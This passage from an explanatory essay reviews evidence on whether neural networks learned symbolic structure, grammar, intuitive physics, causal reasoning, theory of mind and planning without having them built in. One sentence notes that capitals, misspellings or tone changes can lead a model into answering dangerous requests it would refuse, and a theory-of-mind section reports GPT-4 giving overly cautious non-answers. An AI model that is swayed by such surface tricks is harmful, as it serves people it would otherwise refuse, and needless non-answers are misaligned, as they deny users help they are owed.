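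This is a demanding test, because many reasonable equations fail it. Roles based on neighbouring letters fitted worse than roles based on position, even though they gave the equation far more numbers to adjust. When networks learned to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter, the equation without order fitted well, so networks evidently developed this structure when the task required it.

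The researchers also examined seven language models and studied one, OpenAI's openly released GPT-OSS, in detail. It did arithmetic, judged logical arguments, predicted the output of short programs and rewrote sentences. Replacing its representations of the input with those computed from the equation lowered accuracy by at most 2.36 percentage points on any task.

They then edited single role-filler pairs. For −2 + 3 × −4, which equals −14, they subtracted the part that represented 3 in its position and added the part for 8 in the same position. The model should then answer −34, and such edits worked 97.8% of the time. In another test, moving "polite" from one role to another made the model treat "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%.

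A network might still store "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as two unrelated items, which is what Fodor and Pylyshyn had objected to. To check, the researchers fitted the equation without certain pairs and then tested it on them. If the network had no general way of combining words with roles, the equation could place the missing items only by chance. Three missing items have six possible orders, so it would get the order right one time in six. The equation did much better than that for almost all the networks, though not for GPT-OSS's arithmetic.

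McCoy and colleagues describe what the representations look like but not how the network computes them. They chose tasks whose structure they already understood and supplied the possible roles themselves, so they have not yet shown the same structure in open-ended conversation or long pieces of reasoning.

### Good structure, uneven generalisation

A network with compositional representations should handle new combinations easily, but many networks have handled them poorly. In a 2020 experiment by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, for example, networks trained with "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop a well-organised representation only for the combinations in its training data.

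McCoy and colleagues hypothesize that a network could have orderly representations of everything it has seen but no reliable way to extend them to new cases. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older program that gives each word a vector. The vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", comes close to the one for "queen". But word2vec is only a lookup table, so if "queen" had never occurred in its training text, nothing would have put its vector in the right place. McCoy and colleagues have not shown that this limitation explains the failures of large models.

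Such failures are less obvious in language models, which were trained on far more combinations. Griffiths and colleagues give the example of a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to have been in the training data. They still see a gap between models and people, though a smaller one than before. For example, capital letters, misspellings or a change of tone can lead a model to answer a dangerous request that it would otherwise refuse.

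### Grammar without a built-in tree

The best-known argument for innate symbolic structure concerns grammar. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children acquire rules that the sentences they hear don't fully determine, so they must begin with some knowledge of how language works. This knowledge would include that sentences are trees, in which words form phrases and phrases larger phrases.

Chomsky's standard example is turning a statement into a question. Given "The professor who the painter will encourage would visit the musician", a rule that moved the first auxiliary verb to the front would produce "Will the professor who the painter encourage would visit the musician?" The correct question begins with "would", because it belongs to the main clause, while "will" is inside the phrase describing the professor. Children rarely try the simpler rule, which Chomsky took as evidence that from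 the start they expect sentences to have a tree structure.

Language models can learn such rules from text. When McCoy's group asked GPT-OSS to turn sentences like this one into questions, it was right more than 96% of the time. It did equally well at changing sentences to the present tense, which requires matching each verb to its subject rather than to the nearest noun. In "The important detective who recommended the astronauts recognized the tall detective", the second verb must become "recognizes", although the plural "astronauts" comes right before it. Edits to the model's representations worked well when they were based on sentence structure and badly when they were based on word order alone, so the model was using the structure.

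Models also apply grammar to sentences they have not seen. According to Griffiths and colleagues, about 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure found in no sentence of its training data, and they generally followed the rules of English. However, McCoy and colleagues found that models summarise a complex sentence at its final full stop mainly by word order. Word order fitted those summaries substantially better than roles in a syntactic tree did.

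In 2023 the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that language models refute Chomsky's approach to language. Many linguists disagreed, and one of their replies was that a model trained on trillions of words is little evidence about how children learn language, since children hear far fewer. This is a good defence of the view that children are born with some knowledge of grammar, but not of the claim that engineers must build syntax trees into a machine.

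Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull objected that language models explain nothing about human language, because they can learn languages that people can't. The following year, Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this by training small versions of GPT-2 on altered English, in some cases with shuffled words and in others with rules based on counting. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered kinds. The objection was therefore too sweeping, although learning English more efficiently than these alternatives falls far short of having a child's expectations about grammar.

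Training can also supply some of those expectations. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths used meta-learning to give a network a preference for rule-governed languages, and the network could then learn new formal languages from a few examples. They chose the preference, but instilled it through training rather than by building in a grammar.

### Unnecessary, or necessary and learned?

This record can be read as showing that symbols were unnecessary. Griffiths and colleagues argue that compositionality, producing new sentences and learning rapidly can no longer show that the human mind works with symbols, because networks show all three. They think symbolic systems still describe the problems a mind has to solve, such as following a grammar, even if it solves them by other means. McCoy, one of those colleagues, gives symbols a larger role in the 2026 study. On that reading, networks succeed at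 symbolic tasks because they have learned structures that work much like symbols.

The second reading is better supported on tasks with a clear structure. Researchers found roles, fillers and links between them in the networks, and altering them changed the answers as predicted. Before this work, Marcus had said that finding parts that correspond to variables, bindings and operations would be a victory for both sides. There is now good evidence for variables and bindings, but operations are less well understood, apart from a few circuits such as the induction head.

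But the structures are only approximately symbolic. Edits to them worked nine times in ten, whereas edits to a true symbol system would work every time. In one test, a decoder trained to reconstruct sentences from GPT-OSS's own vectors was right 71% of the time on those vectors and 96% of the time on the tidier vectors from the equation. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the network's version is a noisy form of an exact structure, a possibility that Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma left out. The noise may be useful if it comes from combining strict rules with the looser statistical patterns that language also contains.

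The design claim fails on either reading, because nobody built variables or a grammar into these networks. Engineers did design attention, which resembles the way a computer looks up an item in memory and so made binding easier to learn. Attention was not essential on simple tasks, where perceptrons and recurrent networks without it also developed roles and fillers. People also supplied training data that included language, mathematics and computer code, all of which already have symbolic structure. Griffiths and colleagues leave open whether a network could develop the same abilities from data with less symbolic structure.

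Variable binding and grammar therefore arose through general training. The results for reliable compositional generalisation are more mixed, because small networks needed targeted practice to achieve it and large ones still had gaps. Researchers have found symbol-like structure in successful networks, but another kind of system might achieve general intelligence without it.

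## Did models of objects, causes and other minds have to be built in?

Besides variables and grammar, which help with thinking about any subject, the lists called for knowledge of particular subjects, above all how objects behave, what causes what, and what other people believe. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* describes the knowledge of objects and minds as "start-up software", because having it in infancy can speed up all of a child's later learning. For example, a child watching someone play a new video game can infer that the character on the screen wants some things and avoids others. The usual argument for giving such knowledge its own machinery is that it appears early in childhood. The case for causal machinery rests on a more mathematical argument, that correlations alone do not determine what causes what.

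### Surprise as a test of physics

Babies can't describe their expectations, so psychologists show them something like a magic trick and measure how long they stare. In one classic experiment, a plank tips over and hides an object behind it. Sometimes the object props the plank up, and sometimes the plank falls flat on the floor, as if the object had vanished. If babies stare longer at the impossible version, they probably expect hidden objects to go on existing.

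Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues (2018), in *Probing Physics Knowledge Using Tools from Developmental Psychology*, adapted this method for neural networks. They made matching pairs of possible and impossible clips for five principles. Objects persist, keep their shape and colour, follow continuous paths, do not pass through one another, and stay in a container when it moves. Instead of staring time, they measured how much each new frame changed the network's beliefs about the scene:

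D = Σ q(z) log(q(z) / p(z))

Here p(z) is the probability that the network assigns to a description z of the scene before processing the frame, and q(z) is the probability it assigns afterwards. If the network assigns 99% probability to the plank staying up and the frame shows it still up, D is about 0.01. If the frame shows the plank lying flat, D is about 4.6. The training videos included planks that fell flat for ordinary reasons, so a flat plank was not surprising in itself.

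Some researchers had given their systems a ready-made physics engine, software that calculates how objects move. Piloto and colleagues used a network that learned only from video, and concluded that intuitive physics might not be far out of reach. In 2025 Quentin Garrido, Yann LeCun and colleagues reported that intuitive physics emerges in networks trained to predict natural videos. Others are less sure, and *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) recommends a newer test, IntPhys 2, which adds moving shadows, natural obstructions and moving cameras.

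### Video models at the edge of a table

Surprise tests are fairly easy, because a network only has to score the impossible clip as more surprising than the possible one. In *The Flip Test*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) set the harder task of predicting what happens next. They made pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes. In one pair, a box rests a few millimetres before or beyond the point where it would fall off a table. Eleven video models had to continue each picture as a video, and two other AI models judged which outcome each video showed.

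A model passes only if it gets both pictures right, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

| System | Simulated pairs | Realistic pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Best video model (Gemini Omni Flash 1.1) | 5.3% | 31.3% |
| The same model when told the outcome | 60.7% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, answering in words | – | 87.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, measuring the picture with code | – | 93.3% |

The video models scored below chance because they usually showed the same outcome for both pictures in a pair (72% of realistic pairs and 89% of simulated ones), which guarantees a failure. They were about as likely to change their prediction after a shift that didn't affect the outcome as after one that did. Larger models and models trained specially for physics did little better. When told what would happen, the best model could usually show it, so its main problem was predicting the outcome.

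Language models that accept pictures did much better. Gemini 3.6 Flash changed its answer for 61% of the shifts that mattered and 15% of those that didn't. Gemini 4 Argon's errors were concentrated near the tipping point, and almost all of those disappeared when it wrote code to measure the picture. Adding a physics engine to the measurements changed fewer than 1% of its answers, so the engine was unnecessary here, although advocates of built-in physics would have expected it to matter. But each task depended on a simple quantity, such as how far a box sticks out, and scenes with many moving parts might need a simulation.

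On this evidence, models acquired basic expectations about objects through general training. The language models also learned to predict outcomes in training, but their developers have not disclosed how much of that training targeted this ability. Tools supplied the precision needed near a tipping point. Video generators are still weak at predicting outcomes.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

Other researchers look inside networks for a world model, an internal representation, usable for prediction, of how things are and how they change. Board games are convenient for this because the board is the whole "world". In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to add a legal next move to a list of Othello moves. A move in Othello is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The training data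 contained only the names of squares, with no description of the board.

The researchers looked for the board with probes, which are small, separate classifiers trained to extract a fact from a network's internal activity. They trained 64 probes, one for each square, to classify the square as black, white or empty. The probes were highly accurate, so the network contained information about the board. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers changed its internal activity until a probe indicated a different disc on a square. The network then tended to choose moves that were legal on the altered board.

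At first this worked only with two-layer probes, which can do some computation of their own. Linear probes, which only calculate a weighted sum, did badly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found the reason. The network labels discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player whose turn it is, so the label for a black disc changes with every move. Linear probes trained to detect "mine" and "yours" worked well. This strengthens the original finding, because a weighted sum can't compute the board position by itself.

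Other networks show similar results. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), interventions worked about as well in a network with half as many layers. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports evidence of an internal board from experiments with seven kinds of language model trained on the game.

### Taxi routes with detours

Keyon Vafa and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The models nearly always produced legal turns and found valid routes between places they had not seen paired in training. But the map the researchers reconstructed from the models' routes contained streets that do not exist, some of which would have to pass over others.

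The researchers then forced detours by occasionally replacing a model's chosen turn with another legal one. A driver with an accurate map would find a new route from there. Models trained on efficient routes often failed, even when detours were rare. Models trained on random walks through the city did much better.

This difference probably explains part of the conflict with Othello-GPT, whose training games consisted largely of random legal moves. Random games and random walks lead to unusual positions, so a network needs to keep track of the board or the map to predict what is legal. A network trained only on efficient routes can predict well using a patchwork of familiar ones. Together, the two results show that a network can form a world model without anyone designing it, but that nearly perfect performance on ordinary cases does not prove it has one.

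### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question. Suppose doctors have records of 200 patients, some of whom took a drug:

| Illness | Took the drug | Recovered | Did not take it | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 | 18 (90%) | 80 | 64 (80%) |
| Severe | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| All | 100 | 58 (58%) | 100 | 70 (70%) |

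In the notation that *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gives for the levels, the questions are:

1. **Association, P(y | x):** How often did patients who took the drug recover? The answer is 58%, compared with 70% of those who did not take it, so the drug looks harmful.
2. **Intervention, P(y | do(x)):** How many would recover if doctors gave everyone the drug? Half the patients have the mild illness, so the answer is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%. If nobody took it, the figure would be 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%. The drug helps, and it looked harmful only because most of those who took it were severely ill.
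3. **Counterfactual, P(yₓ | x′, y′):** A severely ill patient did not take the drug and did not recover. Would the drug have saved this patient? Out of 100 such patients, 30 would recover without it and 50 with it. If it never harms anyone, it would save 20 of the 70 who do not recover without it, or 29%. If it helps some patients and harms others, it could save as many as 50 of the 70, or 71%.

No experiment can decide between those last two figures, because nobody can both take the drug and not take it. Even the answer at the second level depends on the assumption that severity is the only thing that affects both who takes the drug and who recovers. *RAudit* (2026) describes the causal hierarchy theorem, the general result that we cannot answer questions at one level with data from the level below.

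The theorem is about data on the variables in question, such as drugs and recoveries. Text also contains the results of experiments, explanations of mechanisms and instructions for calculating causal effects, so a language model may be able to learn about causes from it, as a student can learn from a textbook that a drug works without running a trial. Some researchers still infer that language models must be stuck at the first level because they learn statistical patterns in text. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), a list of requirements, says that a system that can only model associations cannot reliably answer questions about interventions, counterfactuals or mechanisms.

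### Reciting causes or reasoning about them

A weaker criticism is that language models are "causal parrots", a phrase from a 2023 paper by Matej Zečević and colleagues. On this view, a model that outputs "smoking causes cancer" is repeating a sentence from its training data, and it would fail to work out a new causal relationship.

The CLadder test tries to separate the two abilities. It has about 10,000 problems covering Pearl's three levels, each stating which variables affect which and giving all the numbers needed (*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, 2026). A model could in principle solve them without knowing anything about the subject. *What General Intelligence Requires* reports that leading models scored close to the maximum on association but well short of it on the other two levels. Between 2024 and 2026, reasoning models narrowed the gap on the lower levels. The list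 attributes this mainly to better imitation of causal language, and notes that performance drops sharply when testers rename the variables or use unfamiliar causal structures.

When *Caliper* (2026) changed the names in CLadder problems, the accuracy of five models fell by an average of 7.6 percentage points on interventions and 2.7 on counterfactuals. Qwen2.5-7B went from 61.8% to 52.0% on interventions. The questions have yes-or-no answers, so 52.0% is close to chance, which supports the charge that models recite. But the models with published scores were small, and several did little better than chance even with the original names, so they are a poor guide to what the largest models can do.

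Open-ended questions are harder because they don't state the causal structure. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked models to trace the consequences of hypothetical changes. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but all the models were far from perfect. They generally did better on science and technology, where the mechanisms are more stable. Developers have since released stronger models.

Models therefore learned about ordinary causes from general training. They became better at solving explicit causal problems with the targeted training that produced reasoning models, but were still weak at open-ended counterfactual reasoning in mid-2026. These tests all measure behaviour, so they can't show whether a model that answers correctly has an internal causal model of the situation.

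### Tests of false belief

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. The standard test is the false-belief task. In the version in the roadmap by Adams and colleagues, Ben moves a ball while someone else is away. To pass, a child must distinguish what the absent person believes from what is true.

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 did as well on theory of mind tasks as nine-year-olds. The published version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), used a stricter test with 40 new tasks. Each task had eight versions, including some in which the character knew the truth, and a model had to get all eight right to solve the task. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks, while GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds.

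Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, had replied to the first report. Ullman, who was also one of the researchers behind *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, changed small details of Kosinski's stories. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn with a label that says "chocolate". GPT-3.5 gave these probabilities that Sam would believe the bag contained chocolate:

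| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend Sam believes has said that it contains popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | 87% |

GPT-3.5's answers also changed with details that have nothing to do with minds. An accidental extra space in the story about the transparent bag changed its answer about what Sam loved eating from popcorn to chocolate. Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score. A machine that answers a hundred easy multiplications correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261 probably has not learned to multiply.

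### Were the alterations trivial?

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 matched or exceeded people at understanding false beliefs, hints and irony, but did worse at recognising faux pas. In one story, Lisa calls Jill's curtains horrible just after Jill has put them up, and the test asks whether Lisa knew they were new. GPT-4 usually said there wasn't enough information. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 always gave the right answer, so the problem was excessive caution.

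They also gave Ullman's altered stories to 757 people, who failed half of them. This undermines the assumption that the alterations are trivial for anyone with a theory of mind. GPT-3.5's answer that Sam would believe a label she could not read is still wrong, but some of the stories may test attention to physical details rather than theory of mind. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it.

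This weakness has persisted. de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on Ullman's changes. Claude got full marks on 10 of 14 stories when it could reason first, and half of the available points overall when it could not. With reasoning, it failed only the four in which someone returns to a room and can see that an object has moved, because the containers are transparent or the object is on top of them. GPT-5 got partial credit for two of those four. The researchers think reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, and does not give them a new kind of theory of mind.

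### Playing against other minds

Story questions make the model an observer. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) instead required models to produce beliefs in other characters by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants. Its success varied more than theirs when the setting changed, for example from a hotel to a military base.

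In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and models play games against an adaptive opponent. In one game, an employee chooses to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did in that game and did better than they did in a version of rock-paper-scissors. People had only three or four seconds for each choice, which may have put them at a disadvantage. GPT-4.1's average payoff rose from 18.5 to 27.8 when the researchers told it to predict the opponent's move before choosing its own, so its low score without the instruction did not mean it lacked the ability.

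Beliefs about beliefs are much harder. A question such as "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is?" can be easy if all three watched the cake move together, because a single event settles the answer. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that only 2.5% of the hardest questions in one popular test required a different event for each level of belief, and introduced new questions that all did. On these, GPT-6 Sol, answering directly, scored 92% with one level and 32.5% with four. People scored 6.7% with four levels, but this was in a small pilot test where they could not reread the stories.

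In a scaffold that You and colleagues also built, the model turns the story into a list of who saw what and who knew about it, and a conventional program looks up the answer. This raised GPT-6 Sol's score on four-level narrative questions to 76%, from 42% with step-by-step reasoning. Engineers clearly got better results here by adding a component, but people can barely do this task either.

### The same machinery for beliefs and photographs

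*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) examined how much theory of mind can come from general training alone. It tested 41 openly released models, including many that had only learned to predict text. Fourteen models' answers depended on whether a character had seen an object move. The best models, including one not trained to follow instructions, were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size, and the largest models tested were far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

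Brain scans give researchers a reason to expect separate machinery for reasoning about other minds. One brain region, the right temporoparietal junction, responds much more to false beliefs than to out-of-date photographs, although the two pose the same logical problem. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) made a similar comparison inside the language model Qwen2.5-14B in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*. In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves before it moves to Juniper Lane. In another, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves. The third problem is a Python program that copies a list before changing the original. Alice's belief, the photograph and the copy all preserve the old state.

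The researchers transferred the output of one attention head at a time from one problem to another and measured how the answer changed. Heads in the middle layers signalled whether the belief, photograph or copy was out of date, and heads in later layers retrieved the answer. Largely the same heads did this for all three kinds of problem. Adding the signal from photograph stories to belief stories shifted the answers slightly more than adding the signal from belief stories did. The signal from Python code had about three-quarters of the effect.

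The capacity to handle simple false beliefs arose in general training, and targeted training in reasoning made it more reliable. Models still made mistakes with transparent containers in the early 2026 tests, and they remain weak at deeply nested beliefs without a scaffold. Sahin and colleagues found no part of the network that dealt only with beliefs, which counts against the component claim. They examined just two models on simple problems, so such a part may still exist. But on those problems the models gave the answers that people give, and they processed a person's mistaken belief much as they processed an outdated photograph.

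## Did visual structure, search and planning have to be programmed?

For objects, causes and other minds, critics mostly pointed to things that networks could not do, but their best evidence that visual structure and search had to be programmed was a successful system, AlphaZero. DeepMind presented it in December 2017. It learned Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself, and played all three at an unprecedented level. DeepMind had described its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, as starting "tabula rasa" (with a blank slate). Marcus replied that people had programmed the decisive parts.

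### What people built into AlphaZero

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A separate program, Monte Carlo tree search, uses these numbers to look ahead. It tries promising moves and replies, runs the network on the positions they lead to, and averages the results. Training then adjusts the network to better predict the search's move choices and the game's result, so the next search starts from better estimates.

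Marcus pointed out that much of this did not come from learning. The network was convolutional, which let it recognise a pattern of stones wherever it appeared on the board. The tree search was conventional symbolic software. The programmers supplied the board and the rules of each game. AlphaGo Zero also had a procedure that exploited the rotations and reflections of a Go board. The developers left this procedure out for chess because a rotated chess position is not equivalent to the original.

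Marcus therefore saw these programs as hybrid systems that supported his own position. He noted that DeepMind's earlier program for Atari games had no built-in rules or tree search, and suspected that it could not have learned Go. This was a good argument against the phrase "blank slate", but a weaker one for the claim that the built-in parts were necessary, because nobody had yet reported what happened when one of them was missing.

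### Recognising pictures without convolution

Convolution builds in most of translation invariance by using the same small filters across the whole picture. If a cat moves ten pixels to the right, a filter's response to the cat's ear moves by the same amount. Convolution also builds in locality, because each filter covers only neighbouring pixels.

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues removed most of this structure in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). Their Vision Transformer cuts a picture into square patches and processes them as a language model processes words. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes 196 patches of 16 by 16. The network adds a learned label to each patch for its position, but at the start of training these labels don't indicate which patches are neighbours. The network can combine information from any two patches from the first layer on.

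Vision Transformers trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million labelled pictures, were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size, but more data reversed the order. In one pair of networks that needed similar amounts of computation, the transformer did much worse after training on 9 million pictures but better after training on 90 million. After training on about 300 million, the largest Vision Transformer reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, against 87.54% for a convolutional network trained on the same pictures, and took about a quarter of the computation to train. Putting convolutional layers in front of the transformer helped small models slightly and made no difference to large ones.

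The trained network had learned some of the missing structure. Patches that were near each other, or in the same row or column, had developed similar labels. Some attention heads in the early layers drew mainly on nearby patches. These heads were less common in versions with convolutional layers in front, so they probably do the same job as those layers.

This mostly supports LeCun's opinion that a network without convolution would work just as well but take longer to train. The Vision Transformer needed more pictures, although at large scale it needed less computation. It also kept a little built-in visual structure, since people decided to cut pictures into patches, and part of each layer applies the same weights to every patch. Convolution is therefore a useful assumption when data are scarce, but enough data makes it unnecessary.

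Marcus wrote that he would be "astonished" if a version of AlphaZero without convolution, or something that did similar work, performed as well with comparable training time. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that uses AlphaZero's training method, has since built networks from transformers. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes one such network, BT4, which takes in the 64 squares as a sequence and plays at grandmaster level. BT4 does not conclusively refute Marcus's prediction, because he was thinking mainly of Go, where a local pattern means much the same thing in most places on the board, and because Leela's developers adapted their transformers to chess.

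### Learning the rules

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, took out the rules. AlphaZero's search had used them in three places: to work out the position after a move, to list the legal moves and to recognise the end of the game. The new program, MuZero, replaces all three with a model that it learns. The model consists of three functions:

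s = h(observations)

(r, s′) = g(s, a)

(p, v) = f(s)

MuZero uses three functions. The first turns the board or screen into a list of numbers that represents the current state. The second takes a state and an imagined action, and gives the expected reward and the next state. The third gives a probability for each action and an estimate of the final result. To look three moves ahead, MuZero applies the second function three times without running the game.

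In training, the program plays real games and adjusts all three functions so that r matches the rewards, p matches the search's choices and v matches the results. Nothing requires s to resemble a board. MuZero also learns to ignore illegal moves in its imagined games, because they never occur in the games it trains on. The real game still supplies the list of legal moves for the current position.

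MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, with a smaller network. It also set a new record on a collection of 57 Atari games. Marcus had expected one system for both board games and Atari to need more built-in machinery than DeepMind had used for either. MuZero needed more than the Atari program but less than AlphaZero, so he was wrong that the rules of the games had to be built in.

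He was still right about the search, which people had written by hand. To choose which move to examine next, MuZero picks the one with the highest value of approximately

Q + 1.25 × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average result so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has examined it, and N is the total for all moves. Suppose the search has examined one move 60 times, with an average result of 0.6, and another 4 times, with an average of 0.5. If the network gave them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, the first scores 0.68 and the second 1.10, so the search examines the second move next.

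Search was important in training too. A version of MuZero trained on Ms. Pac-Man without search improved more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Once trained with search, however, MuZero played Atari games well even when it chose actions from the network alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the network had absorbed the benefits of the search.

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how far a trained network can replace search in chess. They took positions from 10 million human games and used the chess engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which gave them 15 billion estimates. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, it rates every legal move and picks the one it rates highest, without trying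 out any replies.

On the website Lichess, the network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people, but only 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, almost the same as AlphaZero with search. It could not have done this from memory, because fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions were in its training data.

The rating against people may overstate the network's strength. People tend to resign when they are losing badly, whereas programs play on and may punish the network's occasional blunders more severely. The network also had trouble finishing games because it sometimes switched between several ways to win. When its top five moves all looked almost certain to win, the researchers let Stockfish choose, so the rated games included a little search.

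A more serious objection is that the network learned from a search engine's judgements. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), a report from the Leela project, describes the work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a transformer. Leela's own networks learn from games they play using tree search, rather than by copying Stockfish. These results show that a network can play very well without searching during the game, but not that it could have become so good without search in its training. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model that picked up chess from text, comes closer to testing that. It solved 66.5% of the puzzles and was rated 1755 against programs.

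Search also still helps strong networks. In a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, Leela's better network was rated 2418 by itself and 2858 with search. Given that 440-point gap, the version with search should score about 93% in a match between the two. The best chess programs still use search that people wrote separately from the network.

### Stacking blocks

The rules of chess never change, but general planning means finding a sequence of actions for whatever situation and goal someone describes. A standard test is Blocksworld, in which a planner may move only one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. If block C is on A and the goal is to get A onto B, the plan is to put C on the table and then put A on B.

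Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University used such problems to argue that language models could not plan. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), by Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, GPT-4 solved about 34% of 600 problems with three to five blocks. The older GPT-3 solved only about 20%, even after extra training on 1,000 solved problems. When the group disguised the names of the actions and objects but left the logic unchanged, GPT-4 never solved more than 9%, even with detailed instructions to track the state of the blocks. The disguise would not affect a conventional planner, which ignores names. The group concluded that the models relied mainly on matching patterns, which was a reasonable reading of these results.

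A year later, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) found in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* that the best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of the problems, but none reached 5% when the names in the problems were disguised. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the original problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. On larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and plans of at least 20 steps, it solved 23.6%. It took an average of at least 40 seconds per problem, while a conventional planner solved every problem in the original set in about a quarter of a second each.

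Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new problems of eight kinds, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, and gave the language models no tools. A separate program checked every plan.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
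| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (conventional planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem when they were disguised. It did not recognise the other four but still solved 134 of those problems, compared with 141 under their ordinary names, so familiarity explains little of its success. Conventional planners use far less computation and have a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible. They were also much better at some kinds of problem, such as one involving routes for planetary rovers, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31 of 45 and Gemini solved 16.

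Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's large improvement over GPT-4.1 mainly to training on problems that require reasoning. That is plausible, but the models also differ in other ways. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published a cleaner comparison, between one model before and after such training.

### How a model learned to check its work

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) began with DeepSeek-V3 Base, a model trained to predict text. They gave it problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding, and told it to write out its reasoning before its answer. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right and the output followed the required format. They gave this first version, R1-Zero, no worked examples of how to reason.

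The model writes several attempts at each problem, and the training method compares the reward r for each attempt with the average of the group:

A = (r − average) / standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so A is 1.73 for the right attempts and −0.58 for the wrong ones. Training makes the text of the right attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. If attempts that express doubt about a step and go back to it are right more often than others, training makes both behaviors more common, although nobody asked for either.

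During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became much longer, and it increasingly checked results and tried alternative approaches. Partway through solving an equation with nested square roots, one intermediate version produced the words "Wait, wait" and "aha moment", then started going through the steps again. In Soar, by contrast, people had programmed what the system did when it got stuck.

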